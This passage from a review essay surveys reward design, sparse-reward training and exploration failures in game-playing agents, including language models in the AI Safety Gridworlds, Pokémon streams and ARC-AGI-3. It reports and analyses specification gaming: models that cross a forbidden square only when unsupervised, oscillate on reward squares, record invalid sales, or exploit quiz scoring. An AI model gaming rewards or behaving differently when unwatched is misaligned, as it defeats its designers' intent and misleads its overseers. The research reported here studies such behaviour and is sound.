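Motif also reduced one exploit of the game's score. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills that would otherwise score for the player. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, though the second figure varied widely between runs. The reward still depended on the instructions given to Llama 2, whose preferences began to favour attacking the pet when the researchers told it to prefer combat.

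### Rewards written as program code

In other recent systems, a language model writes the reward function as code. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) cites two earlier successes. In Minecraft, these rewards raised task completion by 15 percentage points over hand-written ones. In a car-racing task, letting the language model correct its own work raised the success rate from 9% to 74%.

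Reward code usually adds up several bonuses, and it has to keep track of which ones it has already given. *SCALAR* (2026) has a language model write reward functions for Craftax, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and tells the model that the software will call the function independently at every step. A function without memory cannot give a bonus only once, so it has to subtract reward for losses as well as add it for gains, as potential-based shaping does, to stop the agent from collecting the same bonus in a loop.

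Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied faults in reward functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, for grid games in which the agent must find keys, open doors or avoid lava. The reward functions could store information from earlier steps, which made one-time bonuses possible. The most common faults were misunderstandings of the game's interface and "reward flooding", in which bonuses for intermediate steps accumulate and outweigh the reward for finishing.

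Adding a reward function that the language model wrote in one attempt could make agents perform worse. In LavaGap, agents reached the goal in 64% of episodes with the sparse reward alone and in 38% with the added function, although results varied a lot between runs. In the larger version of DoorKey, success depended almost entirely on which function the language model wrote. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between functions, but only 0.3 between training runs with the same function.

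Wang and colleagues therefore trained an agent briefly on each function and checked the results for problems. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent finished fewer than 20% of its episodes, the software sent the language model a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without completing the task. The language model then rewrote the function, up to three times. With these revisions, the success rate in the larger DoorKey reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for the sparse reward alone. In KeyCorridor it rose from 31.2% with a single attempt at the function to 86.7%.

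Much of the improvement seems to have come from telling the language model about common mistakes rather than from the test runs. When the first attempt included the same advice, the benefit of revising depended on the game and the language model, and none of six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The check also needs a reliable measure of success. It would miss the exploit in a game where nobody has defined success, or where the test for success has a loophole like the one in NetHack.

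No general figure seems to exist for how often agents exploit rewards written by language models. Success rates do not measure this, because an agent can also fail when its reward is too weak or the code misreads the game. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about testing language models, argues against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate. It recommends that researchers report the number of independent runs, how they define an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed. Klissarov and colleagues' second version of the oracle task tests the last of these.

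Eureka, an earlier system that many of these methods build on, generates many reward functions and trains an agent on each. According to *RDA* (2026), Eureka revises these functions using only statistics, such as the average of each part of the reward. A boat that circled for points instead of racing would still score well on such statistics. *RDA* has a model examine images of the agent's play to work out what went wrong.

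Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, also rely on watching the agent. A language model writes a batch of reward functions for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from a short description of the goal. The system trains an agent on each of the most promising functions, and a model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs. A person then comments on the winner, and the comments go into the instructions for the next batch. The final agents were competitive with GT Sophy, an agent that races better than top human players and was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long time.

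To save training time, the software first discards functions that disagree with earlier choices by the video model. If a function ranks P of n earlier pairs of clips in the same order as the video model did, its alignment score is

$$\sigma=\frac{2P-n}{n}$$

which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for guessing and 0.6 for 80 pairs out of 100. This filter has the same weakness as the reward model in the Pong test, because it rests on play that earlier agents have already shown. It cannot be expected to reject a function with a new kind of loophole, so Ma and colleagues depend on the video model or the person to notice the exploit once an agent has learned it.

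## Game agents built on language models

A language model's training text covers keys and doors, and often the game it is playing, so its first attempts at a game like Montezuma's Revenge are far from random. But it still has to succeed occasionally to learn from a reward, and a flawed reward can teach it the wrong behavior, just as with a small network.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares them with each other instead of with a learned estimate of the usual return. If attempt i has a return of rᵢ, its advantage is

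$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the group's average return and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the moves in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts earns 1 and the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4.

If all eight attempts earn the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, whether they all failed or all succeeded.

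Prior knowledge makes such groups less common, but often not by enough. Random play opens the ten-choice combination lock about once in 9.8 million tries. A model that got each choice right half the time would open it once in 1,024 tries, a success rate of about 0.1%. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is then

$$1-0.999^8\approx 0.008$$

so more than 99% of groups teach the model nothing. Groups of 64 attempts would contain a success about 6% of the time, at eight times the cost.

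Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a training run on a task far beyond the model's ability, where the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. In another run, on competition mathematics, 70% of steps had no reward, and Verma nearly stopped it. But the model was learning steadily from the groups of attempts with mixed results, so a large share of wasted groups does not necessarily mean that training has failed. Verma recommends checking beforehand how often a model's attempts differ, starting with easier tasks, and giving partial credit. Partial credit keeps groups varied for longer but also gives the model more ways to exploit the reward.

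In a game with a penalty for each step, failed attempts of different lengths get different scores, so a group of attempts without a success can still change the model. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on small grid games. They used GRPO with groups of four attempts and at most 50 steps per episode. In one game, Island Navigation, the agent loses 1 point per step and must reach a goal without walking into the water, which also ends the episode.

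Suppose all four attempts miss the goal. Two end in the water after 3 and 10 steps, and two wander until the time limit, so the returns are −3, −10, −50 and −50. Training reinforces the two attempts that ended in the water because their returns are above the average of about −28. The three smaller models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook it for the goal, since both end the episode. Reaching the real goal earns about 45 points, so heading for the water was a local optimum. One run with the largest model escaped it, but other runs of that size did not do so reliably.

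Training worked much better on Distributional Shift, a game in which the agent must walk around lava whose position changes between training and testing. Before training, two of the four model sizes averaged exactly −52 points with every random seed. All four still improved steadily, so some of their training attempts must have scored higher than others, which gave GRPO something to reinforce.

### The safety gridworlds in text

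These games come from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small tests published in 2017. Çağatan and Zhao presented them to language models as grids of letters and symbols. In five of the tests, the reward the agent receives, called the observed reward, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. Three of these show the difference clearly:

- In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, but the goal is to complete laps.
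- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, the agent should water plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered.

Four larger models first played the games without any training on them: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which ("Thinking") reasons at length before answering. In Absent Supervisor, all four took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 of hidden reward. In Tomato Watering, it averaged 13.3 observed and 3.4 hidden. In Boat Race, it ended up stepping on and off a single arrow square, and continued even after its output mentioned that it was going back and forth.

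The evidence for Çağatan and Zhao's claim that this is specification gaming is weaker than it looks. Their prompt gave the model the grid, its own symbol, the four possible moves and a history of earlier observations and actions, but not the goal, the reward or the points earned so far. The model may therefore have gone back and forth because it failed to work out the task. GPT-5-mini's observed reward in Boat Race was only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps.

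When the other Qwen3 model was told to complete laps, to test the effect of ambiguity, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. This was still well below the 48 that the Thinking version reached without being told the goal, so the missing instructions explain much, but not all, of the other model's failure.

Training gives clearer evidence because the models learned directly from the observed reward. The table shows average rewards for the two larger Qwen2.5 models. The figures after training are approximate, and the first row leaves out one of three runs, which made little progress. The 14-billion-parameter runs ended before training fully converged.

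| Game and model size | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |

In these figures, training raised hidden reward from a very low level but raised observed reward more, so the gap between them widened in every row. According to the paper's introduction, however, training fails to improve hidden reward and can make it worse.

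Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. They gave the model credit for single moves as well as whole attempts by comparing different moves made from the same situation. They prompted it to look for unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. They lengthened its record of past steps from 2 to 10. With each of these changes, the model still ended up with the same exploit, though the exploration prompt delayed it. A small bonus for more random output had no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

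They attribute the failures to poor exploration, arguing that the model is competent enough to find a nearby reward at once and so never tries anything else. This fits Island Navigation, where the goal earns far more than the water, but not Absent Supervisor. When no supervisor is present, the shortcut earns the most observed reward, so a model that discovered the safe path would still earn more by taking the shortcut. The larger model's 40 points are close to the maximum, which suggests that it had learned to avoid the forbidden square when supervised and to cross it otherwise, as an agent that perfectly maximised the observed reward would.

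In Boat Race, stepping on and off an arrow earned about 22 points and completing laps earned about 24. A model that discovered laps would gain very little by switching to them, so better exploration alone would help little here too. The paper estimates the maximum at 50 points, but a model that completed laps almost perfectly earned less than half of that.

High hidden reward can also be misleading. A fourth test, Safe Interruptibility, has a square marked I that may shut the agent down on its way to the goal. The agent should not avoid or disable the shutdown to gain more reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden reward of 41.3, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the I for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the square, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A model that understood the square correctly might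 have walked around it and scored worse.

### Gaming after reasoning training

Training on one kind of task may also make a model more likely to exploit the objective in another. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, none of them games. In one, which resembles a quiz, the model learns that a particular wrong answer will probably score highest. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which language models gamed chess and tic-tac-toe tasks.

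One study compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and programming. The later model in each pair gamed the tests more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase is due to greater ability, since the earlier models were sometimes too weak to get far enough to cheat.

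Telling a model not to use the specific exploit reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. The only model that showed no reduction rarely gamed to begin with. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that such instructions would probably work less well in practice because developers would not know every exploit in advance.

### Pokémon without a reward

Unlike agents trained by reinforcement learning in a game, language models that play Pokémon on public streams receive no numerical reward, and their parameters do not change during play. If such a model stalls, it cannot have learned to do so from rewards in that game. A program called a harness sends the model screenshots and some information from the game's memory, and carries out its button presses. Recent events stay in the model's context for a while, and after that it relies on its own notes.

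The best-known stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, is a project by David Hershey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Early in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 78 hours in one run to get through Mt. Moon, the maze-like cave where small networks had farmed health from Zubats. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* compares those 78 hours with the 26 hours an average person needs for the whole game, and attributes the slow progress to poor memory and poor control over its plans.

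In a later run, Claude repeatedly lost fights on purpose. According to Mills, in *The Blackout Strategy*, this began after an ordinary defeat, which sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center. Claude wrongly concluded that it had woken up on the far side of Mt. Moon and recorded the cave as cleared. A second copy of Claude, which checked its work, agreed. From then on, whenever Claude found itself in the cave, it let its whole team faint to get back to the Center. It did this at least eight times in a row, following a strategy document it had written for the purpose.

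Some viewers called this misalignment, but Mills disagrees, and the facts support him. The Atari agent that killed itself in Road Runner earned points by doing so, and more training reinforced the habit, whereas Claude gained nothing from fainting. Losing would have been a sensible shortcut if Claude's note had been true, so the fault lay in the note. Claude took a little under three days to get through the cave. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that another run ended with Claude stuck in a loop because it did not realise it had to talk to a character named Bill.

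Later models stalled further into the game. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 reasoning steps, walking around a gym whose entrance lay behind a tree that the player can cut down. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, the model correctly identified cutting as part of the solution but tried to cut through the roof. It gave up, did something else for 13,000 steps, and found the right tree almost immediately when it came back.

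The same model then spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an office building, more than it had needed for the whole game up to that point. It had to pick up a key card from the floor to progress, but it usually failed to see items on the ground and dismissed them as worthless when it did. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that it later spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion because it kept recording wrong information about which switch opened which barrier. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* attributes the model's progress to persistence, since viewers often declared the run hopeless before the model stumbled on a solution.

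Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, a cave where the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and finished the game in May 2026. One viewer argued that poor reasoning and visual memory also contributed, because Opus 4.6 had sometimes seen the switches but mistaken them for decoration.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of vision, because the harness had also changed to let Opus 4.7 save screenshots for reference and press more buttons per turn. Earlier versions had used the move Dig to leave caves when they were stuck, which reset the puzzles, but Opus 4.7 had thrown away the item that teaches it. Opus 4.7 was quicker to abandon a failing approach, which helped within puzzles but also made it leave caves it could have finished.

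A good map can compensate for a model's poor vision. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps, using a harness that drew a map as the model explored. Its prompts included an instruction to explore everything first. Claude Fable 5, a later model from Anthropic, completed Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots.

These models had also read walkthroughs. qingze's *The Brave Wanderer* reports that Fable 5, playing Pokémon FireRed, wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it. Such knowledge makes Pokémon a poor test of exploration, because a player who already knows where the next reward is doesn't have to find it.

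### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games designed so that no model has read a guide to them. On each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and takes one action (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the main sign of success is reaching the end of a level. The score depends on how many in-game actions the player needs compared with people. The game pauses while the model reasons, and reasoning does not count as an action, so a model does not need to pace back and forth to gain time, as the Sokoban network did.

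*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The foundation examined 160 recordings to find out why the scores were so low. It found that the models often noticed what an action did without recognizing its purpose.

Their knowledge of other games also misled them. GPT-5.5 treated one game as a version of Breakout, although the task was to combine keys. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly thinking that a click teleported its character. This success strengthened the false theory, so the model kept clicking on targets in the second level, which required pushing objects, and never recovered. The false note about Mt. Moon had similarly kept Claude fainting.

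ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains the best available test of whether memory causes such failures. GPT-6 Astra played the same games, with the same scoring, in two harnesses. One carried forward only the notes the model chose to write. The other also preserved its internal reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
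|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory removed nearly all the failures without changing the model's goal. But in Absent Supervisor, a longer record of past steps made no difference, because the model was already collecting the reward it had trained on. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved and effort was set to maximum.

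Software that helps a model record the rules can have a similar effect. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself and 85.1% in a harness with a memory and a working model of each game written as code, although the two tests had different budgets. In *Schema* (2026), a harness built on a similar idea scored 72.9% on ten hard games with Claude Opus 4.8, while a version that described the game in prose scored 58.8%. With Claude Fable 5, the full harness completed all 25 public games in 57% as many actions as people took.

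The leading models now score close to 100% on the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Many smaller models still score far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Sparse feedback alone therefore no longer stops the best language models in games of this size, though these games are short and have fixed rules and clear endings.

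Weaker models still waste many actions. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studies a compressed version of a small Qwen model and describes it as stating rules without testing them. More testing does not automatically help, because checks use computation and every exploratory action lowers the efficiency score.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that submits up to 100 moves at a time. The software stops the sequence if the board returns to an earlier state from the same attempt, and the model then looks at the board and plans again. Unlike the loop penalties that Mudireddy and Patibandla used in Pokémon Red, this rule leaves the reward unchanged. In a check on 9,913 recorded actions, the rule flagged 2,331, nearly a quarter, for returning to an earlier state. Six of the flagged actions would have won a level.
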